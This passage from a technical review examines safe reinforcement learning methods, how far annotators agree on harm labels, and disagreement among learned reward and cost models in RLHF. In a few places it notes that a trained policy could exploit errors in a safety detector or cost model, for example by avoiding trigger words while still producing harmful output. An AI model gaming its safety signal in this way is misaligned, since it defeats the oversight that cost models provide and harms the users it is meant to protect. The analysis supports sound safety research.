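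Chen and Paternain (2024) propose a compromise between the two in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The policy receives a bonus of λ at each step if the current state and the previous N states were all safe. The bonus depends on single steps when N = 0 and on the whole episode when N equals the episode length. A larger N brings the objective closer to the intended constraint but makes its gradient noisier. They used N = 5 in 200-step episodes and aimed for 95% of episodes to be safe throughout. The table gives the reward, with the share of safe episodes in brackets.

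| Task | Single steps | Window, N = 5 | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 373.8 (60%) | 379.9 (87%) | 3.1 (61%) |
| CarRun | 240.7 (56%) | 230.3 (88%) | 71.2 (87%) |
| BallCircle | 103.3 (63%) | 142.9 (84%) | 18.1 (81%) |
| CarCircle | 54.9 (75%) | 63.7 (82%) | 26.9 (96%) |
| BallReach | 0.93 (66%) | 1.48 (80%) | −0.66 (76%) |
| CarReach | 1.18 (89%) | 1.69 (88%) | 0.01 (97%) |

The window beat single steps on both reward and safety in four of the six tasks. The whole-episode version earned little reward on any task, which fits with its gradient being too noisy to learn from. But only this version reached the 95% safety target, and only on two tasks. The multiplier λ rises on average whenever fewer than 95% of episodes are safe, so it should still have been rising when 60% were safe. Either training stopped before the constraint had taken full effect, or a larger λ no longer made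 the policy safer. The reported uncertainties cover variation near the end of training, not between separate runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Collecting more data when the objectives conflict

Most methods collect the same number of samples in every round. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) varies the number according to the angle between the gradient that raises reward and the gradient that lowers cost. An angle above 90 degrees means the two objectives conflict.

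ESPO has no multiplier. Like the offline method of Guo and colleagues, it only reduces cost when the cost is well above the limit, only increases reward when the cost is well below it, and does both in a band between. Within that band, ESPO collects more samples than the default if the reward and cost gradients conflict, and fewer if they don't. It also collects fewer than the default outside the band, because it optimizes only one objective there.

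On three simulated robot tasks, ESPO used 5.1 to 6.2 million samples, while two similar algorithms used 8 million. On two others, it used 7.3 and 7.6 million, while three algorithms with multipliers used 10 million. On the four tasks with learning curves in the main comparison, ESPO also earned more reward while keeping the cost within the limit.

This rule suits tasks in which violations are common enough to measure. When they are rare, it may reduce the sample size when more data is needed. A batch without violations looks very safe, so ESPO would collect less data in the next round. Suppose the violation rate is 1% and the algorithm cuts the batch from 100 episodes to 70. The chance that the next batch also contains no violations then rises from 37% to 49%. The angle is unreliable too, because a cost gradient that is mostly noise is about as likely to appear to conflict with the reward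 gradient as to agree with it. Gu and colleagues mention other adaptive methods, developed for general optimization, that choose the sample size from the gradient's variance. Such a rule would collect more data as violations became rarer, but it too would need enough violations to estimate the variance.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

An average can hide rare high-cost episodes. If one policy has a cost of 1 in every episode and another has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest, both average 1. A *tail-risk constraint* distinguishes them by limiting the average cost of the worst episodes. Over the worst 5% of episodes, the first policy averages 1 and the second averages 20.

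This constraint makes the shortage of data worse, because only one episode in 20 counts toward the average. If episode costs follow an exponential distribution, estimating the mean of the worst 5% takes about 39 times as many episodes as estimating the overall mean with the same absolute precision. If a batch contains none of the second policy's disasters, that policy's measured tail risk is zero.

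When costs are only ever 0 or 1, limiting tail risk adds nothing to limiting the violation rate p. If p is below 5%, the average of the worst 5% of costs is p / 0.05, so limiting it is the same as limiting p. If p is above 5%, the tail average is always 1, and small improvements don't change it. False alarms can push the measured rate above 5%. The chatbot detector in the running example flags 5.65% of responses, so the measured tail average is 1 and would stay 1 even if the chatbot became perfectly safe.

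### What happens when one objective becomes sparse

The studies so far change the algorithm and leave the cost as it is. *PRISM* (van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the algorithm fixed and makes one of several objectives sparse, leaving the others unchanged. This makes it the most direct test of sparsity, although the sparse signal was an ordinary reward for moving forward, not a safety cost.

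The experiments used four simulated robots with two or three objectives each, and an algorithm that trains one network to handle every possible weighting of the objectives. In the dense version, the robot received its forward reward at every step. In the most extreme sparse version, it received the total forward reward at the end of the episode, while rewards for the other objectives still came at every step. In intermediate versions, it received the accumulated forward reward at random moments.

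To compare the results, van der Knaap and colleagues measured *hypervolume*, which is larger when a set of policies offers better tradeoffs. With two objectives, it's the area between the policies' scores and a poor reference point, here −100 on each objective. A single policy that scores 50 and 20, for instance, covers 150 × 120 = 18,000. They report that extreme sparsity reduced hypervolume by 20% to 40%. The averages over ten trials in their main comparison have a somewhat wider range:

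| Robot | Dense forward reward | Sparse forward reward | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.30 × 10⁷ | 0.84 × 10⁷ | 35% |
| Walker2D | 4.21 × 10⁴ | 3.34 × 10⁴ | 21% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 × 10⁴ | 0.97 × 10⁴ | 43% |
| Swimmer | 1.21 × 10⁴ | 1.09 × 10⁴ | 10% |

On all four robots, the policies concentrated on the dense objectives and did not reach a high forward reward. The percentages can understate the damage because the reference point for hypervolume is so low. A single HalfCheetah policy that scored zero on both objectives would have a hypervolume of 1.0 × 10⁴, slightly more than that of the policies trained on the sparse reward.

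This experiment shows that dense objectives can lead a policy to neglect a sparse one even if the sparse signal contains no errors. But the signal still arrived at the end of every episode, as an exact total, whereas most episodes of a fairly safe policy give no information about what causes violations. The delay may also have weakened the forward reward. With a common discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 1,000 steps later counts for only 0.004% of its value, so some of the drop could come from discounting rather than from the difficulty of working out which actions earned the reward. The weights on the objectives also didn't increase when one was neglected, whereas an adaptive multiplier increases once the measured cost passes its limit.

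PRISM turns the sparse reward back into a dense one. A network predicts a reward for each step, and training makes the predictions for an episode add up to the observed total. A second component encourages the robot to make mirror-image movements in mirror-image situations. Together they raised hypervolume above that of the dense version on three robots and matched it on Swimmer. Dividing the total equally among the steps, while keeping the symmetry component, gave moderate results. An equal division ignores which actions earned the reward, so its partial success suggests that timing was a large part of the problem. The predicted rewards can be wrong for individual steps, since many sequences of rewards have the same total.

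### Adding costs before a violation

He, Zhao and Liu (2023) made an early attempt at denser safety costs in *AutoCost*, after finding that two standard algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, kept violating constraints in Safety Gym even with a cost limit of zero. PPO-Lagrangian combines the widely used policy-gradient method PPO with an adaptive multiplier.

He and colleagues first tried a cost for approaching danger:

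cost = max(previous distance − current distance, 0)

where the distance is to the nearest hazard. With this cost, CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned very little reward. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations and still earned a satisfactory reward. The formula gives feedback long before a collision, but it also penalizes safe behavior. A robot that has to pass one meter from a hazard to reach its goal incurs a cost for every step closer, even if it never touches the hazard.

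Without the max, moving away from a hazard earned a negative cost, and this version failed with both algorithms. He et al. explain that negative costs make a limit of zero meaningless. If the nearest hazard stays the same, the costs over an episode add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. A robot could hit the hazard halfway through, return to its original distance, and have a total cost of zero.

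AutoCost automates the search for a better formula. It starts with 50 small neural networks that each assign an extra cost to the robot's sensor readings. It trains both algorithms with each network, keeps the five networks that lead to the fewest real violations, and randomly changes them to produce the next generation. The best network penalized states close to a hazard, in effect adding a safety margin. It brought both algorithms to zero violations on the task used for the search and on three others with a different goal or type of obstacle. It also worked with a wheeled robot. With a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, but CPO failed to learn the task. The extra cost reduced reward, though by less than a hand-tuned margin that also eliminated violations.

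Each generation of the search takes 100 full training runs. The selection step would also be subject to the optimizer's curse if the violation count came from a faulty detector or too few test episodes.

### Learning step costs from one label per episode

Sometimes the only available label is whether a whole episode was safe. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) train a model to estimate each step's contribution to that label. The model estimates the probability that the episode is safe so far, which can only stay the same or fall as the episode continues. The cost of a step is the drop in the logarithm of this probability. For example, a step that lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.49 has a cost of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training then limits the average total cost to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to aim for at least 90% of episodes being safe.

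The logarithm makes this limit stricter than intended. An episode with a 1% predicted chance of being safe has a total cost of 4.6. Even if every other episode had zero cost, the limit would allow only 2.3% of episodes to be like this one, although the target allows 10% to be unsafe. Discounting loosens the limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at step 300 counts for only 5% of its value, so a policy could meet the limit and still have too many episodes that become unsafe late.

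Low and Kumar tested the method on 12 control tasks, training each policy eight times. An episode was unsafe if its total cost exceeded 25, but the method received neither the costs nor this threshold. The average cost was below 25 on all 12 tasks. For four of the tasks, the table compares the method with PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs.

| Task | TraCeS: reward (cost) | PPO-Lagrangian: reward (cost) |
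|---|---|---|
| CarCircle2 | 15.2 (11.9) | 16.2 (28.3) |
| Ant | 2,885 (19.5) | 3,313 (14.4) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,373 (22.4) | 3,008 (2.1) |
| Hopper | 1,611 (17.1) | 1,046 (29.1) |

The learned costs usually peaked in the five steps just after the total passed the budget of 25, so they did not accurately show where harm occurred. The step that exceeded the budget received a much higher learned cost than the earlier steps that had used it up, even though each had the same true cost. This matches what the label measures, but it would mislead a designer who wanted to find and reduce every unsafe step.

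The method still needs many labeled episodes, between 2,749 and 5,830 per task on the eight tasks from one of the benchmarks. Low and Kumar also trained the model on existing data beforehand, until it classified about 95% of episodes correctly. That accuracy would mean little if harm were rare. At a violation rate of 1%, a model that classified every episode as safe would be 99% accurate and would assign no cost to any step. A script with access to the true costs produced all the labels, so the experiments don't show how the method would respond to missed harms or false alarms. If a human reviewer wrongly marked a safe episode as unsafe, the model would be trained to assign a cost to a harmless step.

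## How far annotators agree on harm

In the control tasks, a simulator or a script supplied the labels, but chatbot labels usually come from people. Studies report how often these raters agree. The reported figure partly reflects the noise in the safety signal, but it also depends on how common harm is in the sample, how the researchers chose the examples, and which statistic they used.

### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

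*Raw agreement* is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high even when the labels are worthless. Two raters who each mark 99% of responses as safe without reading them will agree about 98% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A is the raw agreement and A₀ is the agreement the raters would reach if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance gives 0. *Krippendorff's alpha* follows the same idea but also works for more than two raters, and on a numerical scale it can treat a small difference as a smaller disagreement than a large one.

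Suppose two raters independently mislabel 10% of harmful responses and 10% of safe ones. Their statistics depend on how common harm is:

| Truly harmful | Raw agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 82% | 70% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 82% | 81% | 0.07 |

The raters are equally careful in every row, yet kappa falls by nine tenths. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that kappa and alpha can be deflated or unstable when one label dominates, so it reports raw agreement beside them. The low kappa in the last row is still informative, because only about 8% of each rater's flags there are correct, and the 82% raw agreement does not show this.

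Raw agreement and kappa can rank raters in opposite orders. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model judged whether counseling responses were harmful. It agreed with one human annotator on 86.8% of the responses (kappa 0.327) and with another on 80.0% (kappa 0.387). The published precision and recall imply that the first annotator called about 90% of the responses harmful, compared with 74% for the second, so more of the first annotator's agreement with the model could have come from chance.

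Alpha is undefined when raters give every item the same label. The raters in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) checked five interviews for antisocial or impolite responses and found none, so their raw agreement was 100% but alpha was undefined. A safety team with this result has no evidence that its raters would recognize a violation.

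Raters can also differ in how much harm they tolerate. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labeled the same 1,050 exchanges. One marked 161 (15.3%) as harmful and the other 103 (9.8%), so they disagreed on at least 58 and kappa could not exceed 0.75. If the limit on the violation rate were 12%, the multiplier would rise in training with the first person's labels and fall with the second's.

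### Are harm labels noisier than quality labels?

Two related datasets allow a direct comparison of agreement on helpfulness and safety, because the same kind of worker judged both. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) used more than 70 crowdworkers to label responses to provocative prompts. Dai and colleagues adopted this procedure and measured agreement on helpfulness, on safety, and on a single overall preference that merged the two.

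Raw agreement can be converted into an error rate under three assumptions: each judgment has two options, one of which is right; the raters err independently; and every judgment has the same error rate e. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

A = (1 − e)² + e², which gives e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

The table gives the agreement in each dataset, with the implied error rate in brackets.

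| Judgment | Dai and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More helpful response | 69.00% (19%) | 62.39% (25%) |
| Safer response | 66.53% (21%) | 60.91% (27%) |
| Better response overall | 61.65% (26%) | not reported |
| Safe or unsafe | not reported | 81.68% (10%) |

Judgments of harm were noisier than judgments of helpfulness in both datasets, but the error rate was only about two percentage points higher. The figures of Dai and colleagues correspond to a Youden's index of 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.57 for safety. Combining the two questions into one reduced agreement more than asking about harm instead of helpfulness, probably because workers also had to decide how much harm a more useful answer could justify.

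The task fits the assumptions only loosely. Workers ranked three to six responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Each pair has two options, but six responses produce 15 pairs, and misplacing one response can reverse up to five of them. The errors therefore come in clusters, and the dataset contains less independent evidence than it would if workers had judged each pair separately.

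Pairs also differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, workers would all judge 38% of the helpfulness pairs correctly and choose at random on the other 62%. Agreement would still be 69%, but the average error rate would be 31% instead of 19%. For safety, the same calculation raises the estimate from 21% to as much as 33%. Workers could mark pairs as invalid, which may have removed some of the hardest ones.

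The workers' labels were probably not independent either. The workers had all passed a test requiring 90% agreement with the researchers' answers, and they had received the same instructions. Any misunderstanding they shared would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. For the safety ranking, Ji and colleagues also showed workers whether each response was already labeled safe or unsafe, and required them to rank every safe response above every unsafe one. Two workers who saw the same labels would agree automatically on many pairs. Without those labels and that rule, the gap in agreement between safety and helpfulness might have been larger.

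Annotators agreed much more on the safe-or-unsafe labels than on either ranking, with a kappa of about 0.63, given that 55% of the labels were "unsafe". Neither dataset has a yes-or-no helpfulness label for comparison, but the result shows that people can be fairly consistent about harm when they have a detailed definition. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports even higher consistency, with an alpha of 0.799 for the harmfulness of model outputs. Alpha varied widely by model, though, from 0.818 to 0.534. Part of this range could reflect how often each model produced harmful outputs.

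These results give little evidence that people are much worse at judging harm than quality. The safety signal may still be noisier in practice, because when harm is rare, as it is in ordinary use, false alarms can outnumber true violations.

### What clearer rules can and cannot fix

Ji and colleagues first asked workers to judge safety and rank the responses in a single step, but rejected every batch they received in the first two weeks. Many of the disputes were about whether a false answer counts as harmful, and how a chatbot should handle subjects such as gun control. The team then split the work into two stages: workers checked each response against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses.

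In quality checks, agreement between the workers' labels and the researchers' own judgments rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. These figures do not measure agreement between workers. Ji and colleagues attribute an increase of about 15% to the two-stage procedure. Some of that increase may have other causes, because the workers also gained experience over those months and their supervisors discussed difficult cases with the researchers almost daily.

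The guidelines decided some questions for the workers. They counted a false answer as harmful only if it concerned safety, law or morality, so a wrong account of a political event was safe, but a wrong answer about how much salt a person can safely eat was not. An answer on a controversial topic had to be neutral to count as safe. Such rules make labels more consistent, but they also make workers apply the researchers' values instead of their own. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their workers had similar cultural backgrounds, which could have narrowed the range of views further.

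Anthropic left harm undefined for its widely used Helpful and Harmless dataset to get more varied data. Workers saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) examined about 4,200 responses that had been judged the less harmful of their pair. By the paper's own labels, 43.7% were still harmful and had been preferred only because the alternative was worse. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and only 11.8% were proper refusals or explanations. Even if workers make every comparison correctly, the data don't show whether a response is acceptable. A cost model trained only on these comparisons could rank responses by harm, but its scores would have no fixed reference point, so their average couldn't be meaningfully compared with a limit.

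### Prompts on which people disagree

Most safety datasets concentrate on clear cases, but *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) focuses on contested ones. A language model rewrote 5,692 prompts at 11 levels of harm, from 0 for benign to 1 for unmistakably harmful. The researchers selected 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle of the range. Then 100 people in the United States each rated all 150 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings varied most for prompts at harm levels 0.4 to 0.8. One contested prompt asked which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

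Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, also collected difficult prompts, keeping those that a group of classifiers rated 35–65% likely to be harmful. Six university students labeled them. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labeled, kappa was 0.55 for safe versus harmful. If about half the labels were "harmful", raw agreement would be about 78%. The students could skip prompts that were too ambiguous, and the team removed 11.4% of all annotations, mostly for this reason, so agreement on the full selection would probably have been lower.

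The students' labels differed from those in the original dataset for 27.5% of prompts, with 15.2% of all prompts moving from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. A classifier trained on the new labels had an F1 score of 0.811 on other safety tests, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the original labels for the same prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts found with the share of flags that are correct. The improvement is small, but it suggests that labels with a moderate kappa, on which people often disagree, can still be useful for training a classifier.

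### Do raters agree with themselves?

Disagreement between two people can reflect different values only if each has a reasonably stable view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often lack one. In one dataset of chatbot conversations, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the PluriHarms data, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference in the wording.

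Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the final labels. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated how much the ratings varied. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, so a low ratio means the person rated prompts on the same theme similarly. People with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the rest. Dropping the less consistent raters therefore makes the labels stricter.

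The abstract states that such filtering changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points. The detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the two halves of the raters, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In simulated votes by panels of five, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the panels contained only consistent raters, and for another 11 when they contained only inconsistent raters. The published 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts.

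The measure of inconsistency also has a flaw, because the prompts within a theme are designed to differ in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 10 to a question about the warning signs of poisoning and 90 to a request for a poison recipe will have a higher ratio than one who gives 90 to both, if their other ratings are similar. Filtering could therefore remove raters who make careful distinctions and keep those who react only to the topic. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

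### Error to remove or difference to keep

Li and colleagues treat disagreement in the same 15,000 ratings as information about people's values. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. These effects were small, with personal traits explaining 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits.

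A language model given 100 of a person's ratings predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. Random slips could not produce this improvement, because they don't carry over to new prompts. But the improvement may not reflect values alone, since some people use higher numbers than others.

These data evidently contain both kinds of disagreement, and they call for different training. If a disagreement comes from error, the response has a correct label, and the developer should try to recover it by collecting more labels, improving the instructions or giving careless raters less weight. If it reflects values, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the share of people who object. The developer could then use that share as the cost, so that a response to which 30% of people object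 costs 0.3. A limit on the average cost would treat ten such responses as equal to three to which everyone objects. More labeling cannot settle whether that is acceptable, because it is a decision about values.

Repeat ratings, which help to separate the two, can be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 annotations would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. But two people who understand "harmful" differently may each be consistent, so repetition would not explain why they disagree. Clearer instructions would resolve their disagreement if it is only about the word, but not if it is about what a chatbot should do.

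Automatic judges may not preserve this information. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked language models to predict what share of people would choose each label in tasks that included detecting hate speech. On items where human raters disagreed, models trained to reason toward a single correct answer beat comparable models trained on human preferences in only 18% of comparisons. A developer who replaces raters with such a judge may get confident labels for the responses that people dispute.

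### What a majority vote hides

Many projects collect several labels and keep the majority's choice. This corrects most occasional slips.

A majority vote discards the margin, so a 3–2 decision enters the training data with the same label as a unanimous one. If each rater independently mislabels 10% of responses, a 3–2 vote for harm is no stronger evidence than a single rater's flag, because the other four votes cancel out. Such a vote is right 90% of the time if half of all responses are harmful, but only 8% of the time if 1% are. Without the individual votes, the developer can't identify these weak labels or estimate how often the raters disagree.

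When annotators disagree about values, a majority vote makes an arbitrary answer look like a fact. Suppose 55% of people consider a response harmful. A random panel of five will call it harmful 59% of the time, and two separate panels will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time. A larger panel is more stable but can completely ignore a minority's view. If 30% of people find a certain kind of joke harmful, a large panel will almost always call it safe. To those people, the labels systematically miss a harm tied to a recognizable feature, and a policy can learn to produce such jokes without being penalized.

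### From borderline samples to ordinary traffic

Agreement on difficult prompts is a poor guide to how often people would disagree about a chatbot's everyday responses. PluriHarms drew 84% of its prompts from harm levels 0.3 to 0.7, a share set in advance. Suppose that 2% of ordinary responses are borderline, and that raters disagree on 30% of those but on only 0.5% of the rest. Raters would then disagree on about 1.1% of all responses, while a study that sampled only borderline responses would report 30%.

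Choosing prompts by a classifier's uncertainty also omits harmful prompts that the classifiers confidently labeled safe, and a policy trained against a similar detector could exploit the same errors. Both collections contain prompts without responses, whereas training requires judging what the policy writes. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* found only weak agreement between labels for prompts and labels for whole exchanges, mostly because models often answered malicious prompts safely.

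Training tends to remove blatant violations first, so borderline cases may matter more as it proceeds. Annotator agreement measured on the original model's responses could then overstate how reliable the labels are for the trained model's responses.

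## Disagreement among learned reward and cost models

People can label only a small share of the responses that a language model writes during training, so developers train reward and cost models to extend those labels to new responses. These models add their own errors. When two models trained on the same labels score a response differently, developers can tell that the scores may be unreliable. But the models can also agree on a wrong score, and comparing them does not reveal that error.

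### How Safe RLHF trains and uses a cost model

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on crowdworkers' harm comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels together. Let C(y) be the model's score for response y, and let s(y) be +1 if the workers labeled y harmful and −1 if they labeled it harmless. If y₁ is the more harmful response in a pair and y₂ is the other, training minimizes

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s(y₁) C(y₁)) − log σ(s(y₂) C(y₂))

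where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The first term rewards the correct order. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Suppose a harmful response scores 1 and a harmless one −1. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the first term at 0.13, because the order and the gap are the same. But the harmless response now scores 2, and its label term rises from 0.31 to 2.13. The labels therefore fix the zero point, which comparisons alone leave open.

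Policy training then limits the average score to at most d, which was 0 in the first of three rounds and −3 in the other two. This does not directly limit the violation rate. If 10% of responses scored 20 and the rest −3, the average would be −0.7, which meets a limit of 0 but not −3.

Dai and colleagues updated the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (average cost − d)

where α is a step size and the average is a running one. With this rule λ never reaches zero, but it recovers slowly once it is small. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 points over the limit, a multiplier of 1 grows by 8% in one update, while a multiplier of 0.1 grows by only 0.8%.

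The experiments date from 2023 and used Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. On a test set of mostly provocative prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, and 2.45% after the three rounds. Human ratings rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the standard Elo scale means beating the original model in about 89% and 80% of comparisons. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two goals as well as the adaptive multiplier.

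The table gives the accuracy of the learned models on held-out labels. The last column is for separate models trained on data from all three rounds and used only for evaluation.

| Model and task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking pairs | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking pairs | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

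The cost model ranked pairs less accurately than the reward model in two of the three rounds and on the combined data. Part of the shortfall comes from errors in the labels. The workers' agreement rates imply that they mislabeled about 19% of helpfulness comparisons and 21% of safety comparisons, so even a perfect model would match only about 81% and 79% of the labels. If the models' errors are independent of the workers', the combined reward model is wrong about 11% of the time and the combined cost model about 14%. The cost signal is therefore only slightly noisier than the reward signal, as it is in the human labels.

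The rarity of violations matters more. If the combined cost model missed 14% of violations and wrongly flagged 14% of safe outputs, only about 13% of its flags would be correct for a policy with a violation rate of 2.45%.

### Can pairwise training make a safe response look unsafe?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that comparisons can outweigh the safe-or-unsafe labels. A prompt with k responses yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. If one harmless response is slightly worse than the others, each comparison with them pushes its score up, possibly above zero.

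Suppose the worst of five harmless responses scores 0 and the other four score −1. Each of its four comparisons pushes its score up with a strength of σ(−1), or 0.27, for a total of 1.08. Its harmless label pushes the score down with a strength of σ(0), or 0.5. The upward push is stronger, so training would move this harmless response into the harmful range.

However, the loss published by Dai and colleagues includes both labels in every pair. The label then counts four times, for a total downward push of 2, and the score falls. If training could set each score freely, and the rankings and labels were consistent, no harmless response could finish above zero. If the highest-scoring harmless response had a positive score, its label in each pair would push it down with a strength above 0.5, while a comparison with another harmless response would push it up with at most 0.5, so its score would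 keep falling.

The objection is stronger for a real network, which can't set each score freely because similar responses share parameters. Pandit and colleagues give examples of harmless responses that the Safe RLHF cost model scored as harmful. One, which scored 0.80, told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. They attribute such scores to trigger words like "lock picking" and "dangerous". If they are right, the errors are systematic, and a policy could learn to avoid those words while still producing harmful responses.

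The alternative is a classifier trained only on safe-or-unsafe labels, which outputs a score between 0 and 1. It gave the lock-picking answer 0.05 and matched about 92% of human safety judgments. Any information that could help a malicious user is labeled unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intent. This makes labeling more consistent, but people who think intent matters would consider some of the labels false alarms.

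Dai and colleagues had earlier found evidence against training on labels alone. When they used a safety classifier's output as the cost, training reduced harm much less efficiently than with their combined cost model. One possible reason is that all harmful responses get the same label, while comparisons also show which of two harmful responses is worse. The two studies used different classifiers and data, so their results don't establish which approach is better.

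Pandit and colleagues also replace the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty on any excess over the limit:

R(π) − λ max(0, C(π) − d)

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most R_max / λ, because the penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any possible gain in reward. The published theorem also allows rewards as low as −R_max, but λ must then be twice as large for the same guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 would require a λ of 1,000. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ in practice, so their guarantee is weaker than in this example.

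With noisy labels, a fixed weight acts like a capped multiplier because it can't grow indefinitely when false alarms alone keep the measured cost above the limit. But with a fixed weight, the limit has no effect on training.

Human evaluators preferred the method's responses in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This result combines the effects of new data, a new cost model and a new penalty. None of these changes protects against errors in the labels.

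### Measuring disagreement between models

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much reward models differ when trained on the same data. They trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small open model, on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the network and trained ten output layers, or *heads*, on top of it. Each head computes its own score from the same internal representation of a response.

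The ten heads were tested on the ordinary chat, difficult chat, reasoning and safety parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better response. On every part, the variance of the ten scores for the better response averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. In the usual preference formula, a 2-point lead gives a response an 88% chance of being preferred. The heads also differed on the gap between the better and the worse response, so different zero points don't fully explain the disagreement.

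These results don't show that disagreement is larger on safety. The reported lower bounds are the same for all four parts. Each head predicts a single overall preference, so the experiment has no cost model to compare with a reward model. The measured disagreement is probably an underestimate, because ten separately trained networks would have more ways to differ than ten heads on one frozen network.

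Another approach is to train a single model to predict a variance along with each score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, treat the value that people place on a response as a normal distribution with a mean r and a standard deviation v. The probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is then

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(v₁² + v₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This variance represents disagreement between people. More training data should reduce the disagreement between heads, but it won't make people agree.

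Comparisons alone can't determine the variance, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues add two *anchor* labels, which record whether a response exceeds a low and a high threshold of quality. Suppose a response has an 84% chance of exceeding a low threshold of −1 and a 50% chance of exceeding a high threshold of 1. The mean is then 1, and the low threshold is one standard deviation below it, so the standard deviation is 2.

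With one of the training datasets and a 3-billion-parameter model, an ordinary reward model chose the better response in 71.7% of RewardBench pairs. Predicting a variance without anchors raised this to 73.2%, and adding anchors raised it to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Fang and colleagues got the anchor labels from a separate reward model or from large language models used as judges, so some of the improvement may come from those models' training. Their own training data covered general preferences, so this study doesn't show whether variance is larger on safety either.

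### Subtracting disagreement from the reward and adding it to the cost

A developer can use disagreement to make training more cautious. The adjusted score of a response is

(mean reward − k × its standard deviation) − λ (mean cost + k × its standard deviation)

where k sets the degree of caution. Suppose a developer has four cost models and several reward models, with k and λ both equal to 1. The cost models score two responses as follows, and scores above zero mean harmful.

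| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, mean (standard deviation) | 6 (0.5) | 5 (0.5) |
| Scores from the four cost models | −3, −3, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −0.6, −0.6 |
| Cost, mean (standard deviation) | −1 (2) | −0.8 (0.2) |
| Mean reward minus mean cost | 7 | 5.8 |
| Adjusted score | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Without the adjustment, A ranks above B because it has a higher reward and a slightly lower average cost. But two of the four cost models place A in the harmful range. The adjustment reduces A's score by 2.5 and B's by 0.7, so B ranks higher.

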